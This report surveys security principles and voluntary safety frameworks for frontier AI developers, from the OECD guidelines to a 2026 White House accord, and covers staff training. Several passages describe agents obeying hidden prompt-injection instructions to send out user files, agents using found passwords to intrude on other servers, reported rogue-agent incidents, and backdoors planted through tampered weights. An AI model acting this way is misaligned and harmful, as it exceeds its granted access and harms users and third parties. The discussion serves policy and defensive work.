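# Security culture and the allocation of responsibility in frontier AI companies under voluntary principles

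## Security principles and what an AI developer has to protect

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. They have to keep intruders out of their computer systems, as banks do, and they also have to answer for what their models do once they are running. Much of what they do in both areas is based on voluntary frameworks, which are commitments that the law does not require. The best known are the frontier safety frameworks, in which developers publish how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models.

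Much of the vocabulary predates the AI industry. A security principle is a general rule for protecting systems that prescribes no particular technical measure, such as reassessing risks regularly. Security culture is the shared habits and expectations that determine whether people in an organisation act securely when no one is checking. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), through which 38 mostly wealthy countries co-ordinate economic policy, combined the two ideas in 2002.

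### The OECD's 2002 Guidelines

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council Concerning Guidelines for the Security of Information Systems*, subtitled "Towards a Culture of Security", sets out the principles. The OECD Council adopted it on 25 July 2002. The principles apply to "participants", meaning everyone who develops, owns, provides, manages, services or uses information systems and networks, from ministries to home users. Each participant's responsibilities depend on its role. An AI developer has most of these roles at once, since it builds a model, runs it as a service and lets its own staff use it.

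The table sets out the nine principles. Its last column gives each principle's nearest counterpart in the Recommendation on Digital Security Risk Management, the successor text that the OECD adopted in 2022.

| Principle (2002) | What participants should do | Nearest principle in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Know why systems need security and what they can do to improve it | Digital security culture |
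| Responsibility | Answer for the security of systems and networks, each according to its role | Responsibility and liability |
| Response | Act promptly and together to prevent, detect and respond to incidents | Resilience, preparedness and continuity |
| Ethics | Respect the legitimate interests of others | Human rights and fundamental values |
| Democracy | Keep security compatible with the values of a democratic society | Human rights and fundamental values |
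| Risk assessment | Identify threats and vulnerabilities and settle what level of risk is acceptable | Risk assessment and treatment cycle |
| Security design and implementation | Build security into systems as an essential element | Security measures |
| Security management | Manage security comprehensively, on the basis of risk assessment | Strategy and governance |
| Reassessment | Review security and change policies and measures as threats change | Risk assessment and treatment cycle |

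Under the Council's awareness principle, participants should know how their system is configured, what updates are available for it, where it sits within networks and what harm its failure could do to others. Under the responsibility principle, everyone is accountable in a manner that suits their role and should regularly review whether their own policies fit their environment. Those who design and supply products should also address security themselves and send out updates in good time. The Council did not ask organisations to name a person responsible for a given risk. It asked participants to reassess all aspects of security "continually" but set no timetable. The only interval in the document is five years, for governments' review of the Guidelines.

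The Council wrote in the preamble that the Guidelines "are voluntary and do not affect the sovereign rights of nations", and that they were not meant to suggest a single solution exists for security. OECD Recommendations are not legally binding. Governments that adhere to one make a political commitment to do their best, while the OECD merely commended this one to businesses. The principles are general enough to have outlasted the networks of 2002 and to apply easily to a company that trains AI models, but that generality also lets very different levels of protection pass as compliance.

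### From security to the management of risk

This series of guidelines began ten years earlier with the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning Guidelines for the Security of Information Systems* (1992). According to the OECD's explanatory account, an expert group under the Australian judge Michael Kirby prepared it in six meetings between January 1991 and September 1992. It also had nine principles, though only some match the later set. Its accountability principle called for the responsibilities of owners, providers and users to be "explicit". Under its awareness principle, these parties were to be able to readily find out what security measures existed. Reassessment was to happen "periodically".

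In 2002 the OECD revised its security guidelines to make every participant responsible for security, focus awareness on risks and what each participant could do about them, and make risk assessment a separate principle. The revision dropped the requirement that responsibilities be explicit, which was arguably a loss. *The Role of the 2002 Security Guidelines* (OECD, 2012) described the revision as a "fundamental paradigm shift" and attributed it to the arrival of the open Internet and general interconnection.

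The United Nations took up the nine headings within five months. Resolution 57/239, the UN General Assembly's *Creation of a global culture of cybersecurity* (2003), dates from 20 December 2002 and lists nine "elements" with the same names in the same order. The Assembly shortened the explanations and specified that risk assessments should be periodic. The resolution only "takes note" of the elements and invites states to take them into account, so it brought them to a wider audience without creating a firmer obligation. The Assembly returned to the theme in December 2009 with *Creation of a global culture of cybersecurity and taking stock* (2010), which covers national efforts to protect critical information infrastructures.

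The OECD changed its outlook more substantially on 17 September 2015, when its *Recommendation of the Council on Digital Security Risk Management* (2015) replaced the 2002 text. It explained its reasons in a companion document, published in *Digital Security Risk Management for Economic and Social Prosperity* (2015). Dictionaries define security as freedom from harm or danger, a condition that one either has or lacks. The drafters thought this incompatible with managing risk, so they kept "security" only as an adjective describing a kind of risk. They also dropped the prefix "cyber" because it made digital risk look different in nature from other business risks. The principles now concerned protecting the economic and social activities that depend on systems and networks, rather than the systems and networks themselves.

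Under this approach, the leaders who run an activity decide how much risk to it they will accept. They can then accept a risk, reduce it, transfer it (for example to an insurer) or avoid it by giving up the activity. At the launch, the OECD director Andrew Wyckoff told reporters that "digital risk cannot be eliminated" (Public Finance Focus, *Digital threats have economic dimension, says OECD*, 2015). The break with the 2002 Guidelines was less complete than the new language suggests, because, as the OECD acknowledged, they had already given up on total safety and on the idea of a fixed perimeter with everything inside it trusted. In 2015 reassessment no longer had its own heading and became part of a continuous cycle of assessing and treating risk.

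The Council repealed the 2015 text on 26 September 2022, the day for which the OECD (2022) had scheduled the adoption of new Recommendations on digital security. Its successor is the Recommendation on Digital Security Risk Management, which Laurent Bernat and Lauren Crean, two OECD officials, describe as the foundation of the organisation's seven digital security Recommendations. It replaces the 2015 text only in part, because national strategies now have a separate Recommendation. The word "culture", absent from the 2015 principles, returned in the title of the new Recommendation's first principle. The OECD also added a principle on strategy and governance, a mention of legal liability and an instruction to "appoint responsible owners of this risk". The Council asked for a report on the Recommendation's implementation and continued relevance within five years, so the first is due in 2027.

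Risk ownership is the most important addition for a company. Bernat and Crean explain that whoever is responsible for the benefits of an activity should also be responsible for its digital security risk, and should not simply hand that risk to technical experts. An incident can cost the organisation and third parties far more than repairing its computers. Security measures can also damage the activity they protect by making it slower, more expensive or harder to use. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre similarly presents security as a way to help organisations achieve their core objectives in the first of its six principles on security culture, according to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC releases principles for strengthening organisational cybersecurity culture*.

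This reasoning works best where the organisation that accepts a risk also bears the loss. That is not always true of a frontier developer, since a stolen or badly behaved model may hurt people who have no dealings with the company. Under the 2022 Recommendation, leaders should take the legitimate interests of others into account, but they still make the decision. For critical activities such as energy, banking and health care, Bernat and Crean say governments should intervene, including to determine what level of risk society can tolerate. A developer under a purely voluntary framework sets that level itself.

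### What a frontier developer protects

The asset most specific to the industry is the model weights, the numbers set by training. Anyone who copies them and has enough hardware can run the model without paying to train it. A thief also escapes the filters, usage limits and account checks that the developer places around its own service, and can train the copy further to weaken its refusals. The developer cannot recall the copy, so it has no remedy comparable to changing a stolen password. An intruder able to alter the weights or the training data could also plant behaviour that appears only under chosen conditions.

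Training methods are harder to protect than model weights. They consist of code, recipes for preparing data, and the results of failed and successful experiments, and employees carry much of this knowledge in their heads. A competitor who learns a method can build its own model without stealing any weights. The obvious protection is to limit who knows what, but this slows research that depends on colleagues reading each other's work.

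The computing infrastructure comprises the data centres, the specialised chips in them and the software that assigns work to the chips. Its owner wants to keep it available at all times and closed to outsiders, who might use it to run the models stored there. User data includes conversations, uploaded documents, program code and sometimes the credentials a model uses to access a customer's other accounts. A developer's duties to protect this data resemble those of any large online service.

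A developer also has to protect the model's conduct, meaning what it writes for users and does on their behalf. Users may word requests to get around its restrictions. Outsiders may hide instructions in a web page or document that the model will read, which is known as prompt injection. Training may also have left the model with unwanted tendencies that can make it misbehave without any attacker.

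A model's behaviour fits the traditional definitions of security poorly. Bernat and Crean describe a digital security incident as an event that disrupts the availability, integrity or confidentiality of data, software, hardware or networks, and thereby harms the activities that rely on them. Theft of weights is a loss of confidentiality, and sabotage of a data centre is a loss of availability. Harmful behaviour by a model is not necessarily a loss of integrity, which the OECD's 1992 definitions tied to data being accurate and complete. A model can give a user dangerous help even when its weights are exactly as training left them.

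### Learned systems

An AI model of this kind learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by its makers. In an ordinary program, a programmer might write a rule that refuses payments above some limit, and a reviewer can read that rule to see what the program will do. The makers of an AI model choose its general structure, the training data and a measure of success. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's weights, often many billions of numbers, in small steps that improve its score on that measure. An individual weight does not usually correspond to any rule that a person could state. The same structure trained on other data would behave differently. Researchers can trace some of the computation inside a trained model, but not enough to predict in general what it will do. Its makers therefore have to run it to find out, and they can never try every input.

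The older security principles fit learned systems awkwardly. A developer can fully meet the 2002 description of awareness by knowing its system's configuration, updates and place in the network, and still be surprised by how the system behaves. In ordinary software, as Bernat and Crean describe it, developers look for vulnerabilities in their code and distribute patches, but a learned system seldom has a faulty line of code to correct. Its developers can train it further or put filters around it, though further training may change behaviour that they meant to leave alone.

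### Security, safety and models that use tools

Security means protecting a system from people who attack it, while safety means preventing harm that the system does. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, summarising the OECD's separate Recommendation on AI of 2019, lists "robustness, security and safety" as a single principle, but security and safety require different ways of thinking. A security engineer assumes an opponent who searches for the weakest point and adapts, whereas much of safety engineering deals with faults and accidents, which involve no opponent. For a model that only produces text, the work divides fairly cleanly. Security staff handle theft of the weights, and the people who train and test the model handle harmful answers.

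The division becomes less clear once a model acts through software tools. Developers now connect models to web browsers, email, command lines and customers' databases, and call the result an agent. An agent might read a web page that contains hidden instructions and send its user's files to a stranger. This is a security failure because there is an attacker, but the model itself causes the harm, using access that the user granted. In another case, with no attacker, an agent trying to finish its task might find a password and use it to enter another company's server. The server's owner has suffered an intrusion like any other, but nothing at the developer is missing or altered, and the failure was in how its model behaved.

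Harm of this kind can occur before a product is released. The OECD has warned that AI systems can cause real damage even during testing, according to HuffPost Greece's *Προειδοποίηση ΟΟΣΑ* ("OECD warning"). ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026) reports that, in Australia, OpenAI apologised for unauthorised access and for its delay in notifying those affected. It adds that the Australian government wants AI companies to report incidents with rogue agents to both the affected organisation and the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency.

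Security agencies recommend controls for AI agents that organisations have long applied to their own staff. Guidance from six agencies calls for "least-privilege" access, under which an agent can reach only what its task needs, along with human approval at set points and continuous monitoring. Digital Policy Alert's *Six international cybersecurity agencies published guidance on careful adoption of agentic AI* adds that the agencies would confine agents to defined, low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. These controls limit the damage whether an outsider has misled the agent or its training has gone wrong, which is useful because a developer may not know during an incident which has happened. A company that assigns intrusions and model behaviour to different departments therefore has to decide beforehand which one handles such an incident.

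## The voluntary frameworks and what they ask of developers

Since 2023, governments and international bodies have asked AI developers to adopt a series of voluntary frameworks. Most cover both model theft and the harm a model causes while running. A company that declines usually faces no formal consequence, though in the European Union it must do more work to prove that it complies with binding rules.

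### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced commitments from seven companies. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* lists them as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) groups the companies' eight promises under safety, security and trust.

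The security promises deal mainly with model weights. Companies agreed to treat the weights of unreleased models as core intellectual property, to give access only to people whose jobs require it, and to store and use the weights in a secure environment. They also agreed to run a programme to detect insider threats, meaning employees or contractors who misuse their access, and to reward outsiders for reporting weaknesses, including "unsafe behaviors". Software companies had long paid bounties for bugs, and the commitments extended this practice to the behaviour of AI models.

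The main safety promise was red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave or help with something dangerous. Companies would do this for every major public release of a new model within the commitments' scope. The tests would cover subjects including weapons, cyber attacks, bias, the model's use of tools and its ability to copy itself. Companies would then publish a report on the tests, the model's limitations and the uses it was unsuitable for.

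Compared with the OECD's principles, the text covers security in detail but responsibility only briefly. On awareness, companies mostly promised to tell users about a model's limits. They did not promise to train their staff or to name anyone who would answer for a particular risk. The commitments on testing and reporting apply to new releases, so a company that keeps selling the same model has no stated duty to test it again.

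At first, the promises about particular models applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier, so products then on sale were not covered. Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023. They accepted a version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), that covered models more powerful than the company's own most advanced model, so a company well behind the leaders could come within scope without surpassing GPT-4. The September version also recognised that responsibilities depend on a company's role in developing a system, as the OECD had in 2002. Apple brought the total to 16 in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

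Companies faced no penalty for staying out or for joining and failing to keep their promises. The White House called the promises "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The companies intended to keep the promises until regulations covered substantially the same issues, which leaves each company to judge when that has happened.

### The G7's Hiroshima code

The administration also wanted an international code of conduct. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as complementing Japan's leadership of the Hiroshima Process, a series of G7 talks on AI. The G7 published the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* on 30 October 2023.

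The code lists eleven actions, several of which closely resemble the White House commitments, but it gives more detail on how a company should organise itself. Developers should adopt and disclose policies on governance and risk management, update them regularly and train staff in their duties. Their security controls should cover physical premises, computer networks and insiders throughout a system's life. They should also keep looking for vulnerabilities and misuse after deployment, which the White House commitments left mostly to outside bounty hunters.

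The code has no list of signatories, but since February 2025 companies have been able to report how they apply it by answering a common set of questions, and the OECD publishes their answers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the first round. Companies that decline to report do not appear on the OECD's website. The common questions make companies easier to compare, but the answers are self-reported and the OECD does not audit them.

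### The Seoul commitments

The UK and South Korea obtained more specific promises at the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government first published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May 2024, the summit's opening day. It said 16 companies, including some from China and the United Arab Emirates, had agreed to the commitments. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Four more companies joined later.

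*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents) repeats most of the White House list almost word for word, including the promise to invest in protecting unreleased weights from intruders and insiders. It adds a procedure for deciding when a model is too dangerous. Each company agrees to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, assess whether its models have reached them, and monitor how close they are. It also agrees to explain in advance which safeguards it will use and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model.

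Signatories also promised to develop internal accountability and governance frameworks, to review them continuously, and to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to the work. This is much closer to risk ownership than anything in the White House text, although a company can still choose the roles. Companies should assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They would tell the public how they were carrying out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial information. They would share more detail with governments and other trusted parties.

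Each company sets the thresholds that will later restrain it. Governments may contribute, and a breach must be identifiable, but no outside body has to approve the level of a threshold. Signatories may also change their approach if they publish the change and their reasons. A company whose new model came close to a threshold could therefore raise the threshold, publish its reasons and still comply with the letter of the commitments. As with the White House promises, a company that declined to sign faced no formal consequence.

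### Companies' own frontier safety frameworks

The Seoul signatories each agreed to publish a frontier safety framework, their own policy on severe risks, by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, says it introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve such policies by December 2025, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

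Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their frameworks before the Seoul summit, and the other nine of the twelve companies on METR's list published theirs afterwards, several in the weeks before the Paris deadline. The timing suggests that Seoul prompted most of these nine, although some companies might have followed their competitors anyway. Ten of the twelve companies were among the original 16 signatories, and the other two, Magic and Nvidia, were not.

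A typical framework starts with threat models, which are plausible accounts of how a model could cause a catastrophe or help someone cause one. The most common threat models involve biological weapons, cyber attacks and the automation of AI research. The developer uses each threat model to set a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which it promises stronger protection. It then tests its models, ideally in a way that reveals everything they can do, because a careless test would make a model look safer than it is. When a model approaches or reaches a threshold, the developer tightens security around the weights and restricts what users can obtain from the model. Most frameworks also contain conditions for stopping deployment or development when the safeguards are not ready.

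OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties the safeguards it requires to a model's capabilities. In the version that METR examined, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can give people with only basic training meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI must then have suitable security controls while developing the model and adequate safeguards before releasing it. The "Critical" threshold includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. At that level, OpenAI must have the safeguards in place during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

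METR found these elements in different numbers of policies:

| Element | Policies containing it, of 12 |
|---|---|
| Measures to restrict misuse of deployed models | 12 |
| Internal or external accountability | 12 |
| Provision for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Timing or frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
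| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out full capabilities | 7 |

Provisions requiring a company to assess how dangerous its model is, and to stop if necessary, are therefore less common than general provisions on accountability and updating. The counts also combine firm and loose wording. Meta said in its policy it would stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and it could not mitigate the risk, while xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". Cohere and Nvidia paid more attention to risks in particular fields of use than to catastrophes. Companies revise these documents often, so the figures apply only to December 2025.

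Staff awareness is not among METR's nine elements. A framework can describe in detail which model capabilities trigger stronger protection without saying how employees would learn of the policy or raise concerns about it. Publication has become less voluntary for the largest developers, because California's Senate Bill 53 requires them to write, publish and comply with such a framework.

### The EU Code of Practice

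The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Companies whose models could pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and adequately protect their models against attack. Because the Act does not explain in detail how to do this, independent experts drafted the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in consultation with companies, academics and civil society. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025.

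The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety and security chapter, each signatory writes its own framework, much as the Seoul companies promised to, but with more instruction on what to include. The signatory defines risk tiers by what a model can do. According to the passage METR quotes, the tiers must be measurable and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them, so the signatory has to decide in advance what would count as more dangerous than its present model. The signatory also states which attackers, including insiders, its security is meant to stop. Further measures cover risk culture, the allocation of responsibility and the events that trigger a new assessment.

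Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. Unlike under the other instruments, declining puts a company at a practical disadvantage. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties but must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means, and the Commission has indicated that they may receive more requests for information.

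### Codes for organisations of every kind

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) applies to any organisation that develops or operates AI systems, including a small firm that adapts someone else's model. Its thirteen principles cover a system's life from design to disposal. The government sets different duties for developers, for "system operators" who put a system to use, and for "data custodians" who control the data it depends on. This turns the old principle that responsibility depends on role into duties an organisation can check.

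The first of the thirteen principles, on awareness, is that organisations should include AI security in staff training and adapt that training to people's jobs. Developers and operators should model threats and manage the resulting risks, and systems should allow for human oversight. Developers should treat a major update as a new version of the model and test its security again. This rule suits learned systems especially well because further training can have side effects. However, the code concerns cyber security, so it offers little guidance on harmful behaviour that involves no attacker.

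The UK government submitted its code to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), whose technical standards are used well beyond Europe. ETSI turned the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, in 2025 and then into a European Standard, EN 304 223. Both follow the same thirteen principles. Companies are not legally required to follow them, but customers can require compliance in their contracts, which gives suppliers a commercial reason to meet the standard.

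The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) takes a broader approach. Due diligence here means a continuing process of finding and addressing the harm a company's business may cause to people, society or the environment. In six steps, the company builds responsible conduct into its policies and management, identifies actual and potential harms, prevents or reduces them, tracks the results, communicates what it has done, and helps to provide a remedy where it has caused or contributed to harm. This approach suits frontier AI because the losses may fall on people outside the company.

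The guidance covers companies throughout the AI supply chain but does not contain detailed security controls for model weights. It applies the OECD's existing guidelines for multinational enterprises. Governments that adhere to those guidelines maintain offices that receive complaints about companies. These offices can offer mediation and publish statements even when a company never agreed to follow the guidelines, but they cannot force it to pay or change its conduct.

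### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

A new voluntary agreement followed in the United States in 2026. In June, President Trump ordered the creation of a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before public release (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). In August, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House to clear up confusion about how the government regulated these models, according to Nolan (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). By then, several developers had found their models intruding on other organisations' systems. Mascellino (*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026) lists four such cases at Anthropic, along with testing incidents at OpenAI and Meta.

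Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

The idea came from one of the companies. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, relays reports by Semafor and Politico that the accord grew out of a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg discussed principles with Huang and circulated a draft, and Huang gathered support among the other guests. Two of Politico's sources said administration officials also helped shape the text.

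The Accord is a single page, followed by a page of signatures. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, where alignment means how far a model behaves as its makers intend. The areas to watch include cyber security, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company also ensures that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", in the wording that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces.
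- **An internal checking team.** Staff with the necessary authority confirm that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that someone fixes the problems they find.
- **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent party makes its own assessment of whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
- **An independent board committee.** Directors receive reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensure that the company deals with any problems.

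The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns that these meetings could raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over alleged co-ordination to slow AI development.

The Accord is more definite than the 2023 commitments about who inside a company checks whom, but it has less on what those checks should achieve. In 2023, companies promised specific measures to protect model weights, while the Accord's four layers do not mention weight theft. The emphasis has moved from stopping intruders to stopping AI models from escaping. The four layers also leave out staff training and the reporting of concerns.

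External audit is the most significant addition, but its value will depend on details that the signatories have not settled. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the text has no rules on auditors' qualifications, independence or methods, and does not require companies to publish the results. Auditors would also check only whether controls are "operating as intended", not whether they are strong enough, so a company with weak controls could pass if they worked as designed.

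Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The Accord has no legal force, provides for no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it. The signatories committed to the measures whether or not the law requires them, and acknowledged that it might make sense "over time" to turn them into laws or regulations. Zuckerberg and Amodei both described the Accord as a start.

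Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the executives agreed to the Accord, but Stan notes that neither company signed. Both companies had accepted the White House commitments in 2023 and the Seoul commitments in 2024. The Accord has no penalties even for its signatories, so declining to sign has no formal consequences.

The original text had no timetable either. The administration supplied one on 3 December 2026, after members of its AI task force met representatives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. SpaceX had acquired xAI, one of the September signatories, in February 2026. According to the White House's account, reported by CNA (2026), each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and the companies are to announce by then a process for introducing controls that monitor alignment in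 critical areas and stop models from accessing systems in unexpected ways.

Minimum standards for those internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review its compliance with the Accord. The order is slightly awkward, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor will need. The timetable also leaves the compliance review to the company's own directors and sets no date for a first audit report or a second committee meeting.

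### The instruments compared

The table compares the main instruments on four of the principles. "None stated" means the instrument has no specific provision, though a company may still act on the matter under its own policy.

| Instrument | Security | Awareness | Responsibility | Review | If a company declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Limit access to unreleased weights and detect insider threats | Publish models' capabilities and limits | Depends on a company's role (September version) | Test and report with major new models | No penalty |
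| G7 Hiroshima code, 2023 | Physical, cyber and insider controls throughout a system's life | Train staff in their duties | Adopt and disclose governance policies | Update policies and monitor deployed systems | Missing from the OECD's published reports |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Robust controls for unreleased weights | Inform the public and governments | Assign roles, responsibilities and resources | Assess risk across a model's life and review governance continuously | No penalty |
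| UK code and ETSI standard, 2025–26 | Thirteen principles, from design to disposal | Train staff according to their jobs | Separate duties for developers, operators and data custodians | Test again after a major update | No penalty, though customers may insist |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | State which attackers security must stop | Promote a healthy risk culture | Allocate responsibility for systemic risk | Reassess at set trigger points | Must show compliance with the AI Act by other means |
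| OECD due diligence guidance, 2026 | No detailed controls for weights | Build responsible conduct into management | Prevent harm and help to remedy it | Track results continuously | Complaint and mediation possible |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Monitor models and prevent unintended access; theft of weights not mentioned | None stated | Internal team, external auditor and board committee | First committee meeting by 31 January 2027; no interval after that | No penalty |

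## Staff awareness and the reporting of concerns

Few of these instruments explain how an employee's awareness of a danger should lead the company to act. Someone has to notice the danger, recognise it as one and report it. Someone with authority then has to listen, and the company has to change what it is doing. If any step fails, the danger goes unaddressed. An engineer may see a model trying to reach a server it has no reason to use and log the attempt as an ordinary software bug. Another may recognise the problem and report it well, but managers may decide that the launch date matters more.

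| Step | What a developer can do | How it commonly fails |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Monitor systems and let staff see logs and test results | Each team holds one piece of the information |
| Recognising | Train staff, run drills and rehearse failures | People get used to odd behaviour |
| Reporting | Offer anonymous channels and forbid retaliation | Staff do not know the channels or do not trust them |
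| Listening | Give reviewers independence and access to the board | Reviewers answer to the people whose decision is in question |
| Changing something | Agree in advance what will stop a launch | Each concern reopens an argument that the schedule wins |

### Whether security training works

Companies usually begin with training. The best evidence on its effects concerns phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive email to obtain a password or install software. Phishing is a serious threat to AI developers because one researcher's login may give an attacker access to training code or model weights.

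*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed a randomised trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large Californian hospital system. Over eight months in 2023, the hospital sent each employee one simulated phishing email a month, using ten different emails in all. Depending on their group, employees who clicked on the link saw either a static training page or an interactive exercise, with advice that was either general or specific to the email they had clicked on. A control group saw only an error message.

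On average, trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email made far more difference. 1.8 per cent of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8 per cent clicked on one about vacation policy. By the eighth month, 56 per cent of all employees had clicked at least once.

One likely reason for the small effect is that people hardly looked at the training. Over half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and only 24 per cent were completed. Employees who completed an interactive exercise had 19 per cent lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who left it unfinished, although people who finish such exercises may be more careful to begin with. With static pages, the odds rose by 18.5 per cent for each additional session completed. The researchers allowed for previous clicks, but this result is also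 hard to interpret because only people who keep clicking can complete several sessions.

The hospital also required all staff to take an annual security course. Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently employees had taken it and how often they clicked. This is weaker evidence than the trial because it compares recent trainees with less recent ones, and a course with a permanent benefit would produce the same result. But a permanent benefit seems unlikely, because earlier studies found that gains from such training fade within months.

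An earlier experiment with 14,000 employees of another organisation was even less encouraging. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain et al., 2021) reports that, over 15 months, 801 employees whom the company had directed to a training page clicked on two or more phishing emails, compared with 647 without training. Employees could skip the training page, and the experiment did not test compulsory training. It did show that staff can detect phishing quickly by reporting suspicious emails, and that they keep reporting them over long periods. In a smaller follow-up by the same group, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), training reduced clicks slightly, but so did emails that only warned of consequences for clicking again.

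Some evidence favours training. Ho and colleagues cite a study of 7,089 organisations in Korea in which those that spent more time on security training had fewer incidents. The link may not be causal, because organisations that take training seriously may also spend more on other protection. Laboratory studies have also found larger benefits, but their volunteers spent several minutes on material that hospital employees closed in seconds.

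An attacker who wants model weights may need only one employee to click a phishing link, so a reduction of under two percentage points offers little protection. A developer should therefore design its systems so that one stolen password is not enough to reach the weights. Staff are more useful as a source of early reports than as the main defence.

### Recognising danger in a model

The phishing trials offer little guidance on whether training helps people recognise dangerous behaviour in a model. The sender of a simulated phishing email knows it is fake, but when something odd appears in a training log, nobody may know at first whether it is a harmless error or a sign of an unwanted tendency.

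*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons for AI from industrial disasters and other failures of large organisations, including the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Some engineers had repeatedly warned against launching in temperatures too cold for the rockets. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for how people at NASA and its contractors had come to accept faults as normal because the faults had no immediate visible consequences. AI developers could make the same mistake if their models often break minor rules in testing and nothing bad follows.

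Rehearsing failure is one remedy. In a premortem, a team assumes that its project has already failed and lists possible reasons, which lets people voice doubts that might otherwise seem disloyal. Developers can also run incident drills or deliberately cause faults to see whether anyone notices. Kroll and colleagues recommend such exercises but warn that the exercises become hazards if people conclude that the safety problem is solved.

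### Channels for reporting

An employee who recognises a danger needs someone to report it to other than the manager whose project is at risk. OpenAI has had an anonymous, 24-hour Integrity Line since April 2024, according to its *Raising Concerns Policy* page. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) reports that Anthropic names three main channels for AI safety concerns and promises confidentiality. The institute, a non-profit that compares developers' safety practices, also asked five companies about their whistleblowing policies. In the answers published in *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI linked to a public policy, at least two other companies had policies they kept private, and one preferred not to answer.

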